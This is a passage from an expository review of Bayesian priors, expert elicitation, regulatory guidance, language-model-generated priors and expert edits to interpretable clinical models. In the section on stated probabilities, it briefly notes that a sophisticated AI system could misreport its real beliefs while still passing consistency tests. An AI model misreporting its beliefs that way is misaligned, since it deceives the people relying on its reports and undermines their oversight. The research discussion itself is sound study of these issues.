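The most direct solution is to take a small random sample, or to measure a random subset of cases with a method known to be sound. Suppose a random sample gives an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 1. This takes only a quarter as many observations as the original measurements if each is equally precise. If the estimate is 3.5, the odds that the expert, rather than the measurements, was wrong rise from about even to 23 to 1. If it is 0.5, the odds are about 100 to 1 that the measurements were wrong. A small sample is enough because it only has to distinguish a value near 0 from a value near 4.

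A second dataset can help even if it isn't random, provided that its flaws have different causes from those of the first. Suppose it also averages 4, with the same standard error and an independent 20% chance of bias. For the expert to be right, two unrelated biases would need to have about the same size and direction, and the odds against her are now nearly 60 to 1. But if the second dataset has the same bias as the first, another average of 4 does not change the odds. For example, records from a second hospital would not confirm the pneumonia model if that hospital also sends asthmatics straight to intensive care.

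Knowing how a bias arises can also help. In the calculations above, the bias could be almost anything between −20 and 20, so the theory of biased measurements predicted very little. Suppose someone who knows the instrument had said in advance that, if it failed, it would read about 4 too high, give or take 1. An average of 4 would then favour biased measurements over a mistaken expert by about 7 to 1.

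The explanation is worth much less if the expert thinks of it only after seeing the result, because people can nearly always find a reason to distrust data they dislike. The MYPAN organisers avoided this problem by asking their specialists how relevant the adult trial was before showing them its results. It also helps if other people can check the mechanism, for example by using hospital admission logs to see whether asthmatics really went to intensive care more often.

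### The toxoplasmosis prevention trial

In the HIV trial that Brownstein and colleagues revisit, the data came from random assignment, and it was the experts who were wrong. Toxoplasmic encephalitis is a brain infection that can develop in people with immune systems badly damaged by HIV. In the early 1990s, doctors hoped that a low dose of pyrimethamine, a drug used to treat the infection, would also prevent it. But even a low dose could be toxic or encourage resistance, so the trial compared it with a placebo while doctors watched both groups for signs of infection.

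While the trial was running, statisticians elicited priors from three HIV clinicians, an epidemiologist and a person with AIDS who did clinical research. None of the five had seen any results. Each first estimated the probability that a patient on placebo would develop the infection or die within two years. They then drew a curve showing how likely they thought each possible value of that probability was for patients on pyrimethamine.

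The statisticians converted these drawings into priors for the hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which patients in the two groups develop the infection or die. A ratio below 1 favours the drug. For example, if an expert expected the drug to reduce the two-year risk from 30% to 15%, the corresponding hazard ratio would be 0.46.

The five experts disagreed widely about the risk on placebo, but all expected the drug to help. Two put their whole probability curve for the risk on the drug well below their estimate for placebo. Taken literally, such a prior gives harm zero probability, so no number of deaths could lead to a warning.

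The drug did not help. Few patients in either group developed the brain infection, and patients on pyrimethamine died at 2.5 times the rate of those on placebo, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 4.8. The trial's monitoring board used conventional statistical rules, not the experts' priors. On 31 December 1991, it recommended stopping the trial because the drug had not significantly reduced infections or deaths, a significant benefit had become unlikely, and the number of deaths on pyrimethamine was a safety concern.

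Statisticians later reran the monitoring with the experts' priors. At each of four dates, they calculated the probability of benefit (a hazard ratio of 0.75 or less) and the probability of harm (a ratio above 1), once with a flat prior and once with a pool that weighted the five experts equally. The warning of harm came later with the pool than with the flat prior. It would also have come later with any single expert's prior, and latest with the priors of the two most optimistic experts.

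A rough calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose an expert expects the drug to halve the death rate and is 95% sure that the ratio is between 0.25 and 1. The expert's figures are invented, but the trial's final results on deaths are real. Switching from a flat prior to the expert's prior lowers the probability that the drug raises the death rate from 99.7% to 74%, and lowers the estimated ratio from 2.5 to about 1.2. The conflict check would have flagged the problem, because the expert's prior gives a result this surprising a probability of about 1 in 1,100.

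The pool was a mixture prior, and as results came in, its weight shifted toward the experts whose predictions had been closest. But all five experts were optimistic, so the weight could only shift to the least optimistic of them. A mixture protects against a mistake only if at least one of its components allows for that mistake. With a sixth, vague component, the data would have outweighed the experts' priors much sooner.

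Brownstein and colleagues think these priors were probably too confident to use in monitoring a real trial, and they ask whether it would be ethical to continue a trial past the usual stopping point because experts had expected the drug to work. They also see a reason to continue, since results strong enough to convince hopeful doctors may change medical practice sooner. That argument is weaker when the emerging results point to harm, because patients who stay on the drug may be hurt while the trial gathers enough evidence to convince the doctors.

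Random assignment justifies siding with the data here, because it left the drug as the only systematic difference between the groups that could explain the extra deaths. The pneumonia records did not come from random assignment, so the doctors were right to distrust them.

### What the FDA asks of informative priors

The FDA's draft guidance on trials meant to show that a medicine is safe and effective recommends that a company specify its prior before the trial and justify it in detail. For an informative prior, the company should explain why the earlier information is relevant and whether a trial without it would be feasible. It should also review all the relevant evidence, including reasons to doubt the drug, and explain why it left out any source. These steps make it harder to build a prior from only the most favourable studies.

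The guidance says that some discounting is often necessary, for example when a trial in children borrows from successful trials in adults. Without a discount, the adult results could meet the criteria for success on their own and would often overwhelm the children's results, whatever those were.

Suppose a trial succeeds if the posterior probability of a benefit exceeds 97.5%, and the prior for the effect, in units of the new trial's standard error, is N(2, 1). This prior carries as much information as the trial and by itself gives a 97.7% probability of a benefit. If the drug does nothing in children, 22% of such trials will still succeed, compared with 2.5% under a flat prior. Doubling the prior's standard deviation reduces the 22% to about 5%.

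The FDA also describes dynamic discounting, which borrows less when the new data differ more from the old. Mixture priors do this automatically. Elastic priors do it with a function that turns a measure of agreement into a degree of borrowing between 0 and 1. The FDA considers dynamic methods useful protection against conflict, but notes that they require more choices, such as how quickly borrowing should decline.

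Before the trial, the company should simulate a range of conflicts between the prior and the data, including one where the drug has no effect. It should also report the prior's effective sample size and plan sensitivity analyses with other reasonable priors. After the trial, it should report whether the prior and the data conflicted and what the results would have been with more or less borrowing.

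The guidance gives expert opinion a limited role. It lists expert guidelines and consensus opinions among the possible sources for a prior, along with earlier trials, laboratory studies and medical records. But it warns that sources other than trials designed for regulatory decisions may need extra work to show that they are reliable. The agency also prefers data on individual patients, which an expert's opinion can't provide. The guidance mentions formal elicitation mainly as a way to decide how much to borrow, and advises companies to consult the agency first. The experts' main job is therefore to judge relevance, such as whether adult data are relevant to children, rather than to estimate how well the drug works.

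The FDA guidance mostly discusses doubts about the earlier information. It suggests adding a bias term to the model when a company suspects that the earlier results differ from those of the new trial. Leaning toward the new data is reasonable when they come from a well-run randomised trial. An analyst who applies the same methods to a biased survey or a set of hospital records would be trusting the data as much as the FDA does, without the randomisation that justifies that trust.

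### Criticisms and the European position

In *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials* (March 2026), the statisticians Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek welcome most of the FDA's draft but worry that companies will choose favourable priors. They want every prior to be clearly stated and readers to be able to see how much it influenced the result. They also argue that the model of the data needs as much scrutiny as the prior, and that either may need revising once the data arrive. This comes closest to treating a conflict as a reason to question both sources. The risk is that a company could revise its model in its own favour after seeing the results.

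Regulators normally limit the type I error rate, the probability that a trial of a useless drug succeeds, to 2.5%. The draft doesn't require this limit for trials with informative priors, a change that Gelman and colleagues call a major break from the past. The draft's reason is that the rate assumes the drug has no effect, while the prior may already contain evidence that it has one. The toxoplasmosis trial shows the weakness of this argument. Experts can be confident about a drug that doesn't work, and the type I error rate is the probability that the trial of such a drug succeeds anyway.

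If regulators strictly enforce the usual limit on the type I error rate, an informative prior may bring no gain in power. At a European Medicines Agency (EMA) workshop in June 2025, the statistician Annette Kopp-Schneider explained that when a best possible conventional test exists, no method of borrowing earlier information can detect real effects more often without also raising the type I error rate. The benefits of an informative prior depend on accepting that the earlier information is relevant.

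Other critics want the FDA to ask for less paperwork. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs*, reports that two industry groups fear the current amount will discourage companies from using Bayesian methods. They also want the agency to make clear that these methods aren't only for children's medicines and rare diseases. The American Academy of Pediatrics is more concerned about how relevant adult data are to children. It points out that these data may suit a teenager better than a small child, so discounting them by the same amount for all children could be wrong for both.

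The EMA has not yet settled on a position. Its *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) acknowledges that companies lack clarity about when the agency will accept Bayesian methods in trials meant to confirm that a drug works. It lists open questions, including how much weight a prior should carry and what to do when a trial can't control the type I error rate. The planned topics include prior-data conflict and robust priors.

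The report on the EMA's *Workshop on the use of Bayesian statistics in clinical development* (2025), which doesn't represent the agency's official views, describes a Bayesian result that the FDA had accepted and the EMA had not. In another case, a company wanted to share survival data between several trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Regulators rejected this as the main analysis because the patients and their later treatments might differ between trials in ways that nobody had controlled for.

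The workshop also covered DINAMO, a trial of two diabetes drugs in children and adolescents. In a conventional analysis, empagliflozin had a significant effect but linagliptin did not. The researchers then ran additional analyses that borrowed from earlier studies through mixture priors, with weights elicited from experts. In these analyses, linagliptin had a 98.2% probability of being better than placebo. The researchers had limited the prior's effective sample size, but participants questioned whether the models fully accounted for differences between adults and children, whose responses to placebo had diverged. The experts' weights can't resolve that doubt, because they are themselves judgments about how relevant the earlier data are.

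The FDA's guidance was still a draft in late March 2026. The EMA plans to publish a draft of its own paper in September 2027 and a final version in June 2028. That paper may cover the repeated use of the same prior information. If several trials borrow from the same adult study and a reviewer later combines their results, the adult study counts several times, and any error in it will look like a finding that several trials have confirmed.

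## Language models in place of human experts

Fifteen specialists took two days to agree on the MYPAN priors. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, can return a prior in minutes, and researchers have begun to use such models in place of human experts. But the model's priors come mostly from written sources, many of which rest on the same kind of flawed data that an expert is supposed to correct.

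### From variable names to a prior

Most of this work concerns regression, which predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of several variables. Each weight, or coefficient, measures how much the outcome changes when its variable rises and the others stay the same. Estimates of the coefficients from only 20 or 30 observations are imprecise, so a good prior could help a lot.

In the simplest version, the analyst sends the model one prompt. In their prompt, Zou and Liu tell the model that it is an expert statistician, describe the dataset, list the name and meaning of each variable, and ask for a normal prior for each coefficient. The prompt does not include the data. The model returns a mean, a standard deviation and a one-sentence reason for each coefficient.

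In *AutoElicit* (2024), the analyst rewords the prompt many times and mixes the resulting priors. The analyst can also add an expert's advice in plain words, and doing so made the predictions more accurate. The method clearly improved predictions of urinary tract infections in a private dataset. In a third variant, the model writes synthetic data, from which the analyst derives the prior.

*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested six leading models and found that their priors were about as informative as five real observations. Such a prior helps someone with 20 observations but makes almost no difference to someone with 500.

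### Hidden names, new data and wrong descriptions

A language model may do well on a public dataset only because its training text included that dataset. Zou and Liu's November 2026 audit controlled for this. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 supplied priors for five of the six main datasets, but most tests used only gemini-3.1-flash-lite, a smaller Google model.

In one control, the researchers replaced the variable names with labels such as "feature_1" and removed the descriptions. Opus then returned a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every coefficient, and the Gemini model returned means at or near zero on all 28 problems. When the researchers forbade zeros, the Gemini model got the sign right 52% of the time, which is about chance. The useful information therefore came from the names and descriptions.

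The researchers collected 1,434 home sales recorded in New York City between 20 May and 30 June 2026, so that no model could have memorised the data. With 20 sales to learn from, the Gemini model's prior gave a prediction error 5.8% lower than the best standard prior centred on zero. The advantage fell to 2.2% with 50 sales and was gone by 100. Memorised sales cannot explain this advantage, but the model could still have learned general relationships from older data, such as how much floor area adds to a price.

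The researchers also gave the columns neutral names and attached the true descriptions to the wrong columns. In all 20 scrambled versions, the prior followed the descriptions. But when they kept the real names and scrambled only the descriptions, the prior barely changed on 17 of the 28 problems. A correct description may therefore not compensate for a misleading column name.

Another test used three problems built from physics and economics formulas that the prompt did not state. The Gemini model gave the right sign for every variable that mattered and a mean of exactly zero for every irrelevant variable, but its magnitudes were inaccurate. An analyst can therefore trust the model more on the direction of an effect than on its size.

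### Twenty answers, one mistake

Zou and Liu subtracted the true coefficients from each answer the language models gave. The remaining errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, paraphrased prompts and the two companies' models. With correlations that high, a prior built from any number of answers is barely better than one built from a single answer.

The average of 20 answers was no closer to the truth than a single answer. Pooling the answers as if they were independent gave much worse results. On a diabetes dataset, the pool's 90% ranges contained 76% of the true coefficients with one answer, but only 10% with 20.

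Much of the shared error arose because the language models tended to return coefficients that describe each variable by itself, not its effect with the other variables held fixed. Suppose a home's price rises with floor area, with a coefficient of 0.6, but falls when the same area is divided into more rooms, with a coefficient of −0.1. If the two variables have a correlation of 0.8 and all variables have a standard deviation of 1, a regression on rooms alone gives −0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.38, because homes with more rooms are usually larger. A model making this error would return a figure like 0.38 for rooms, while a regression on both variables would give −0.1.

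On a dataset of California house prices, this confusion accounted for 97% of the squared error in the Gemini model's prior. Telling the model to hold the other variables fixed, and giving it all the correlations, hardly helped. A newer model, gemini-3-flash-preview, came much closer to the true California coefficients, but its errors still correlated at 0.96 with those of Opus.

### Gains, losses and two safeguards

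To see how often such priors help, Zou and Liu chose outside datasets by a rule they had fixed in advance, which gave 18 distinct problems. For each problem, they used 20 observations and compared the Gemini model's prior with the best standard prior centred on zero.

| Effect on prediction error | Number of problems |
|---|---|
| 1.7% to 7.4% lower | 6 |
| Between 1.2% lower and 3.7% higher | 8 |
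| 8.8% to 57% higher | 4 |

The losses were larger than the gains, although two of the four harmful cases were synthetic datasets whose descriptions did not match how the data were generated. A stronger model might have done better. On a breast cancer dataset outside this group, Opus's prior lowered a standard measure of prediction error by about 11%, while the Gemini model's prior raised it by 16%.

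Since an analyst can't know in advance which kind of problem he has, the researchers tested two safeguards. In the first, the analyst fits the regression with a vague prior and checks whether the coefficients are closer to the means of the language model's prior or to zero. If they are closer to the means, he uses that prior in full, and otherwise he ignores it. The second is a robust mixture of the language model's prior and a vague one.

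The researchers measured how far each safeguard's error exceeded that of the best option in hindsight. The largest excess was 13.9% for the all-or-nothing rule and 7.5% for the mixture. The rule did worst when it rejected a helpful prior, but it also accepted a harmful prior for air-quality data in every trial, which raised its error by 12.5%. The true coefficients there were large, so even a poor prior was closer to them than zero was.

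The model's stated standard deviations call for similar caution. In a test with randomly chosen true coefficients, a prior that used them did about four times as much harm as one with a width determined by the data. When the model's means were good, using its standard deviations instead of a width determined by the data lowered errors by only 0.5% to 2.5%.

### How often the stated ranges are right

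In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek 400 questions about health, personality and jobs, such as what percentage of Germans are extremely conscientious. The models gave an estimate and a 95% interval for each question, but the intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. That is lower than the 65% in the poor result for human experts that Falconer and colleagues cite, though the questions were different.

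Larger models did better. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus's typical error was about 23% of the true value, compared with about 90% for Haiku. More reasoning before answering widened the intervals but did not consistently improve accuracy or coverage.

In a preliminary test with 25 questions per dataset, web search raised the median error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 140% and that of Gemini 3 Pro by 77%. GPT-5.2's error fell by about half, but that could be due to chance. The correct answers were statistics that the researchers had calculated from raw data and that don't appear directly in any publication, so the models may have found similar figures for slightly different groups.

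The researchers corrected the intervals with conformal prediction. On questions with known answers, they divided each error by the width of the stated interval and chose q so that about 95% of these ratios fell below it. For a new question, the corrected interval extends q times the stated width on each side of the estimate. The correction brought coverage close to 95% in most cases. Hobor and colleagues report that q was usually between 2 and 5, which they describe as expanding the intervals two to five times. By their formula, however, the corrected intervals are usually 4 to 10 times as wide as the originals, because they extend q times the full original width on each side.

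Wider intervals don't correct a biased estimate. On questions from an American health survey, the models' median answer was 18%, while the median true value was 40.3%. An analyst who widens the intervals but keeps the estimates will still understate how common most of these conditions are.

### Stated probabilities and decisions

A language model might also state one probability and act on another. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, using four medical diagnosis tasks with GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. In one conversation, they asked the model for the probability of a disease. In another, they gave it the same evidence and asked it to diagnose the disease, rule it out, or defer.

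In all 16 combinations of task and model setting, the model's decision helped predict who was ill even when its stated probability was already known. Adding the decision reduced the prediction error by an average of 15% for Llama, and by 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1. The stated probability therefore leaves out some of what the model has inferred about the patient. An analyst who asks only for a probability misses some of what the model could contribute, though not much with the stronger models.

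The decisions mostly moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose, with one clear exception, Llama on a task about feverish children. Passing such tests wouldn't prove that a model reports its real beliefs, because, as Yamin and colleagues point out, a sufficiently sophisticated system could misreport them and still pass.

### One sentence from a neuroscientist

*HAPBO* (Giroux, Guay Hottin and Bonizzato, 2026) compares a language model's knowledge with that of human experts. Its method speeds up Bayesian optimisation, a way of finding the best setting in few trials. After each trial, a statistical model scores every untried setting, with higher scores for settings that look promising or whose results are uncertain. The next trial uses the highest-scoring setting.

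HAPBO turns a written belief into a number π(x) between 0 and 1 for each setting x and multiplies the score by

$$M(x) = (1-\alpha) + \alpha\,\pi(x)$$

The trust level α is at most 0.9, so a setting keeps at least a tenth of its score even if its belief value is zero. This makes the belief a soft constraint, and good results elsewhere can't permanently rule out a setting that the expert wrongly dismissed.

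One task was to find which electrode on a rat's motor cortex produces the strongest response in a given leg muscle, using 12 trials. The researchers compared three priors, all written in HAPBO's format by the open model Qwen3.5-122B:

| Source of the prior | Result compared with a search without a prior |
|---|---|
| The language model alone | No improvement |
| The language model plus one sentence from an expert | Reached about the same final level in less than half the trials |
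| Data from 17 earlier subjects | Reached about the same final level in less than half the trials |

The expert wrote in one sentence that the top row and the two outer columns of electrodes usually work best. Without that sentence, the language model's single best guess was worse than the average electrode. The prior that the researchers call "human-only" summarizes earlier experiments, so the comparison doesn't show how well an expert's judgment would do without the language model.

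The comparison is also slightly uneven, because HAPBO gives more weight to statements from a person. A medium-confidence belief from the language model alone gets an α of 0.325, while a confident expert's can get 0.9. The extra weight can't explain the whole difference, though, since giving more weight to a bad prior would have slowed the search. The sentence supplied knowledge about this preparation, and the language model mainly translated it into numbers.

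The language model did much better on its own in a field with plenty of written advice. On 40 tasks of tuning machine-learning programs, its priors reduced the average final gap to the best possible result from 0.0092 to 0.0026.

### A glioblastoma study

Evans, Felland and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Derived Priors Can Improve Bayesian Survival Analyses*, used chatbots to analyse 28 patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. Eight had received conventional radiotherapy, and twenty had received a shorter course with fewer, larger doses. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to review the literature and propose priors for the hazard ratio. A ratio above 1 means a higher death rate with the shorter course. A radiation oncologist judged the priors sensible.

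With a nearly flat prior, the estimated ratio was 2.76, with a 95% interval from 0.99 to 10.4. The researchers report almost the same estimate with each chatbot's informative prior and conclude that the result is robust. But the reported estimates don't fit the stated priors. On the log scale, the data give an estimate of about 1.02 with a standard deviation of 0.6, or a precision of about 2.8. Grok's prior has a mean of 0.068 and a standard deviation of 0.093, or a precision of about 116. The posterior should therefore stay close to Grok's prior.

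| Prior | Prior median of the hazard ratio | Reported posterior median | Posterior median by the normal formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.54 | 2.74 | about 1.7 |
| Gemini | 1.10 | 2.68 | about 1.2 |
| Grok | 1.07 | 2.71 | about 1.1 |

The calculation probably didn't use the priors as described. If it had, the probability that the shorter course is worse would have dropped from 97% to about 84% with Grok's or Gemini's prior, and the choice of chatbot would have mattered.

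Evans and colleagues also remark that three human experts would be unlikely to agree as closely as the chatbots did. But language models often make the same errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that the priors are right. The oncologist's approval is limited evidence too, because she may have anchored on the priors she was shown. Asking her for her own estimate before showing her the chatbots' figures would have been a better check.

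### When the data are biased

The safeguards in Zou and Liu's audit give a language model's prior more weight when it agrees with the data. If the data and the prior share a bias, the prior passes the check and makes the wrong answer look more certain. Zou and Liu warn about this for housing, health and finance, where both the data and the prior may reflect past discrimination. If only the data are biased, the safeguards discount a correct prior, as they would a correct expert.

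Sometimes the literature contains the correction as well as the error. The explanation for the pneumonia model's mistake about asthma has been in print since 2015, so a language model may well have learned it. It is much less likely to have learned that a particular hospital changed its admission rules last spring, or which electrodes work best in one laboratory's rats. For that, an analyst still has to ask someone who worked at the hospital or in the laboratory.

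Calibration questions can test a language model, as they test people in Cooke's method. The answers must again come from a source without the suspected bias, and they must also have appeared after the model's training data ended.

Results on newer models are still limited. Giroux and colleagues tested Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 on artificial search problems where the prompt already contained the expert's belief. The most capable of these models translated the belief more faithfully than Qwen3.5 did, but the searches ended with nearly the same results. The test measured translation and did not check whether the newer models give better-calibrated ranges or make fewer of the same mistakes.

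## Building expert rules into a predictive model

The methods described so far adjust estimates of one or a few quantities. A predictive model may combine dozens of variables, and an expert may object to how it uses just one of them. She then needs to see how the model uses that variable and to correct that use without damaging the rest of the model.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and low-risk patients treated at home. Caruana and colleagues report that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, the neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each variable a single weight. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died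 than to a random patient who survived. On a second dataset, the gap was about 0.02.

Another method in the project produced readable if-then rules, including the one that asthma lowers the risk of dying. Asthmatics in the data did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. But the model was supposed to help decide who needed a hospital. If doctors had used it to send asthmatics home, those patients would have lost the care that lowered their risk.

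The researchers were sure that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They knew several ways to fix this, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients, but they were more worried about similar patterns that nobody could see. If pregnant women also got more aggressive treatment, for example, a network might learn that pregnancy lowers the risk. The project therefore chose logistic regression, even though it was less accurate. Logistic regression had learned the same pattern about asthma, but anyone could read the weight for asthma and change it.

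### Models made of separate curves

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the second dataset, which has 14,199 patients and 46 variables, with an additive model:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} f_j(x_j)$$

Here p is the predicted probability of death, β₀ is a constant, and each of the k curves f shows how much one variable adds to or subtracts from the risk score. In logistic regression every curve is a straight line, but here a curve can take any shape. The researchers also added ten terms for pairs of variables. On this dataset, the model was readable without being less accurate. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees and is hard to read.

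A doctor can look at the curves one at a time. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain did too, and the 1990s project had missed both of these effects. The researchers suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate curve showed that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because the records used zero for any normal rate.

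Less readable models can contain the same oddities. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) reports that an additive model trained on these patients predicts a sharp drop in risk after age 100. Two black-box models with nearly the same AUC also predict this drop, but it is harder to find in them.

### Deleting asthma or correcting it

The simplest repair is to set the asthma curve to zero and leave the other curves unchanged. An asthmatic then gets the same score as an otherwise identical patient without asthma. Asthma no longer lowers the score, but the score is still too low if asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

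A doctor can instead redraw the curve so that asthma raises the risk. She then has to decide by how much, and she can't estimate this from the records because they contain few asthmatics who went without intensive care. The new value is therefore an elicited judgment and is subject to the same problems as any other.

Deleting the asthma column and retraining the model is riskier than it looks, because other variables change to make up for the loss. Suppose asthma has a score of −0.5 and wheezing a score of +0.3, and 60% of wheezing patients have asthma, compared with 10% of the rest. In a linear model, retraining without asthma changes the wheezing score to

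$$0.3 - 0.5 \times (0.6 - 0.1) = 0.05$$

The misleading pattern has moved into the wheezing score, where it also affects wheezing patients who don't have asthma. It is therefore usually better to train with the misleading variable included, so that it absorbs the pattern, and then remove its effect. Some of the pattern may still remain in other variables. If low blood pressure also sends patients to intensive care, the blood-pressure curve will include part of the benefit of that care.

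### Curves that may only rise

Experts often know which way a curve should go but not its exact shape. A monotonicity constraint keeps the curve from ever falling, or from ever rising, within a chosen range. Isotonic regression can apply this constraint to a finished curve by finding the closest curve that never falls. It measures closeness by squared differences, weighted by the number of patients at each point.

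The usual algorithm goes through the points in order. When a point is lower than the one before, it replaces both with their weighted average, and it repeats this until no drops remain. Here is an invented example with five age groups:

| Age | Patients | Original score | Score after isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–84 | 400 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 85–89 | 300 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 90–94 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
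| 95–99 | 80 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 100 and over | 20 | 0.10 | 0.42 |

The first drop is from 0.50 to 0.30, so the algorithm merges those two groups, and their weighted average is (200 × 0.50 + 80 × 0.30)/280 = 0.44. The last group's 0.10 is lower than that, so the algorithm merges all three groups, and their average is 126/300 = 0.42. This is above 0.40, so the algorithm stops.

The constraint has also lowered the score for patients aged 90 to 94, a score nobody had questioned. Isotonic regression treats a drop as noise and averages it out. If the drop is due to bias in the oldest groups, averaging spreads the bias to neighbouring age groups. A doctor who distrusts only the last two scores could instead raise both to 0.50, which also gives a curve that never falls.

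### Rules in the training loss

A neural network has no separate curves to redraw, so analysts often add a penalty for breaking the expert's rule to the training loss. For asthma, the program can calculate each patient's predicted risk twice, once with asthma and once without, and penalise the model whenever asthma lowers it:

$$\text{violation} = \sum_i \max\big(0,\; p_i(\text{no asthma}) - p_i(\text{asthma})\big)$$

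A patient whose predicted risk is 10% without asthma and 6% with it adds 0.04. If asthma raises the prediction, the patient adds nothing.

Each part of a logical rule needs a degree of truth between 0 and 1. A common choice is to score a violation of "if A, then B" as max(0, a − b), where a and b are the degrees to which A and B are true. Suppose the rule is that asthmatics with low oxygen are at high risk. If a patient fully meets the condition but the model gives a 0.3 probability of high risk, the violation score is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

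A penalty with a fixed weight has less effect as the data grow. Suppose the data alone would give an asthma score β of −0.5, and the loss is n(β + 0.5)²/2 for n patients, plus a penalty of 50 times the amount by which β is below zero. Setting the derivative to zero gives β = −0.5 + 50/n. With 100 patients, the penalty raises the score to zero, as the expert wants. With 1,000 patients, the score rises only to −0.45. Averaging the error over patients instead of summing it would prevent this. But the model could still satisfy the rule about asthma while reproducing the misleading pattern through wheezing.

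Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Editable XAI*, point out that writing rules into a training program takes technical skills that many experts lack.

### Training around a known bias

Sometimes an expert can identify a bias in the data without knowing the right answer. An analyst can then train a second model on only the misleading information and use it to reduce the main model's reliance on that information.

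*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) applies this to a language task. The model takes two sentences and predicts whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In a widely used dataset, the answer can often be guessed from the second sentence alone. For instance, "Nobody is sleeping" contains a negative word, and negative words usually go with contradictions. Mathew trains a bias model on only the second sentences, so that it can learn only such shortcuts.

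In the standard product-of-experts method, the program multiplies the two models' probabilities during training and discards the bias model afterwards. Suppose the bias model gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 and each of the two wrong answers 0.1. If the main model rates all three equally, the product gives the right answer 0.8, so learning the shortcut would reduce the main model's training loss only slightly. If the bias model gives the right answer only 0.1, the loss is much higher, and the main model can reduce it a lot by learning why the shortcut fails. The asthma curve works in a similar way when an analyst keeps it during training and deletes it later.

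Mathew uses a simpler version, which weights each example by about 1/c^1.5, where c is the bias model's confidence in its top answer. A confidence of 0.95 gives a weight of 1.1, and 0.4 gives 4.0. The drawback is that examples the bias model gets confidently wrong also get low weights, although they are the best evidence against the shortcut.

The main model's accuracy fell only from 89.3% to 89.1%, while its agreement with the bias model fell from 49.85% to 45%. It is hard to say how good 45% is, because a perfect model would agree with the bias model exactly as often as the bias model is right, and Mathew gives that figure as 57.7% in one place and 45.8% in another.

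### What doctors edited

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes how doctors used GAM Changer, a program for editing additive models by dragging, flattening or smoothing their curves. One doctor edited a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was trained on data from 26,564 young patients.

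The predicted risk dipped slightly for temperatures between 103 and 104°F. The team suspected that doctors had given these children fever medicine and waited to see whether it worked, which delayed any sepsis treatment. The doctor flattened the dip so that the model wouldn't underestimate these children's risk. For fast breathing, she used isotonic regression instead of a straight line, which would have erased a plateau that fits children with asthma and other common lung problems.

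Some edits reflected values as well as facts. The doctor raised the risk scores for very low blood-pressure readings, even though they were probably measurement errors, because a false alarm about sepsis is less harmful than a missed case. Wang, Kale and colleagues note that they might edit a prostate cancer model in the opposite direction, since false alarms do more harm there.

The team also edited the pneumonia model. They set the asthma curve to zero, which they call a conservative step, and raised the scores of patients over 100 to match those of slightly younger patients. GAM Changer immediately showed that the age edit lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004 and made the model wrongly predict death for two more of the 28 patients affected. It also showed that a disproportionate number of those 28 were women.

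These displays are part of the program's safeguards. After every edit, the program recalculates accuracy for all patients, for the patients affected, or for a chosen group such as women. It saves each version with a time and a note explaining the change. The log can be used to identify who is responsible for an edit, but not to tell whether the edit was right. Users can undo any edit and must confirm every edit before saving the model. Wang, Kale and colleagues acknowledge that users could still add a harmful bias, by accident or on purpose.

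### Pruning a readmission model

Doctors at the University Hospital Münster checked a whole model in this way. *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) describes the model, which was built to predict which patients would return to intensive care, or die, within three days of leaving it. The researchers used 169 variables from 15,589 stays to calculate 1,423 features, such as a patient's lowest heart rate in the last four hours. An automatic procedure reduced these to 80 single-feature curves and five terms for pairs of features.

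Two senior doctors and the model's developer then reviewed all 85 curves in four hours. They removed 18, mostly because they couldn't interpret them, and kept 67. Five of the removed curves involved a blood-clotting test that the hospital had started to measure differently in 2019, so the old pattern no longer applied.

| Version | AUC | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| 80 single-feature curves | 0.681 | 0.130 |
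| With five pair terms added | 0.646 | 0.113 |
| After the doctors' review | 0.680 | 0.119 |

The second measure focuses on how well a model finds rare events. Both scores rose after the review, which Hegselmann and colleagues take as a sign that the model generalises better. But the doctors had removed all five pair terms, and adding those terms had lowered the scores in the first place. The doctors' version did no better on either measure than the 80 single curves. The small differences are within the margin of error, so the review made the model easier to understand with little or no loss of accuracy, but there is no good evidence that it improved accuracy.

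The team also noticed that they tended to invent explanations for curves without clear evidence. The harder a curve was to understand, the more they relied on the model to be right. Most curves had at least one questionable feature, and Hegselmann and colleagues expect that another team would have removed different curves.

### Why held-out accuracy can't judge an edit

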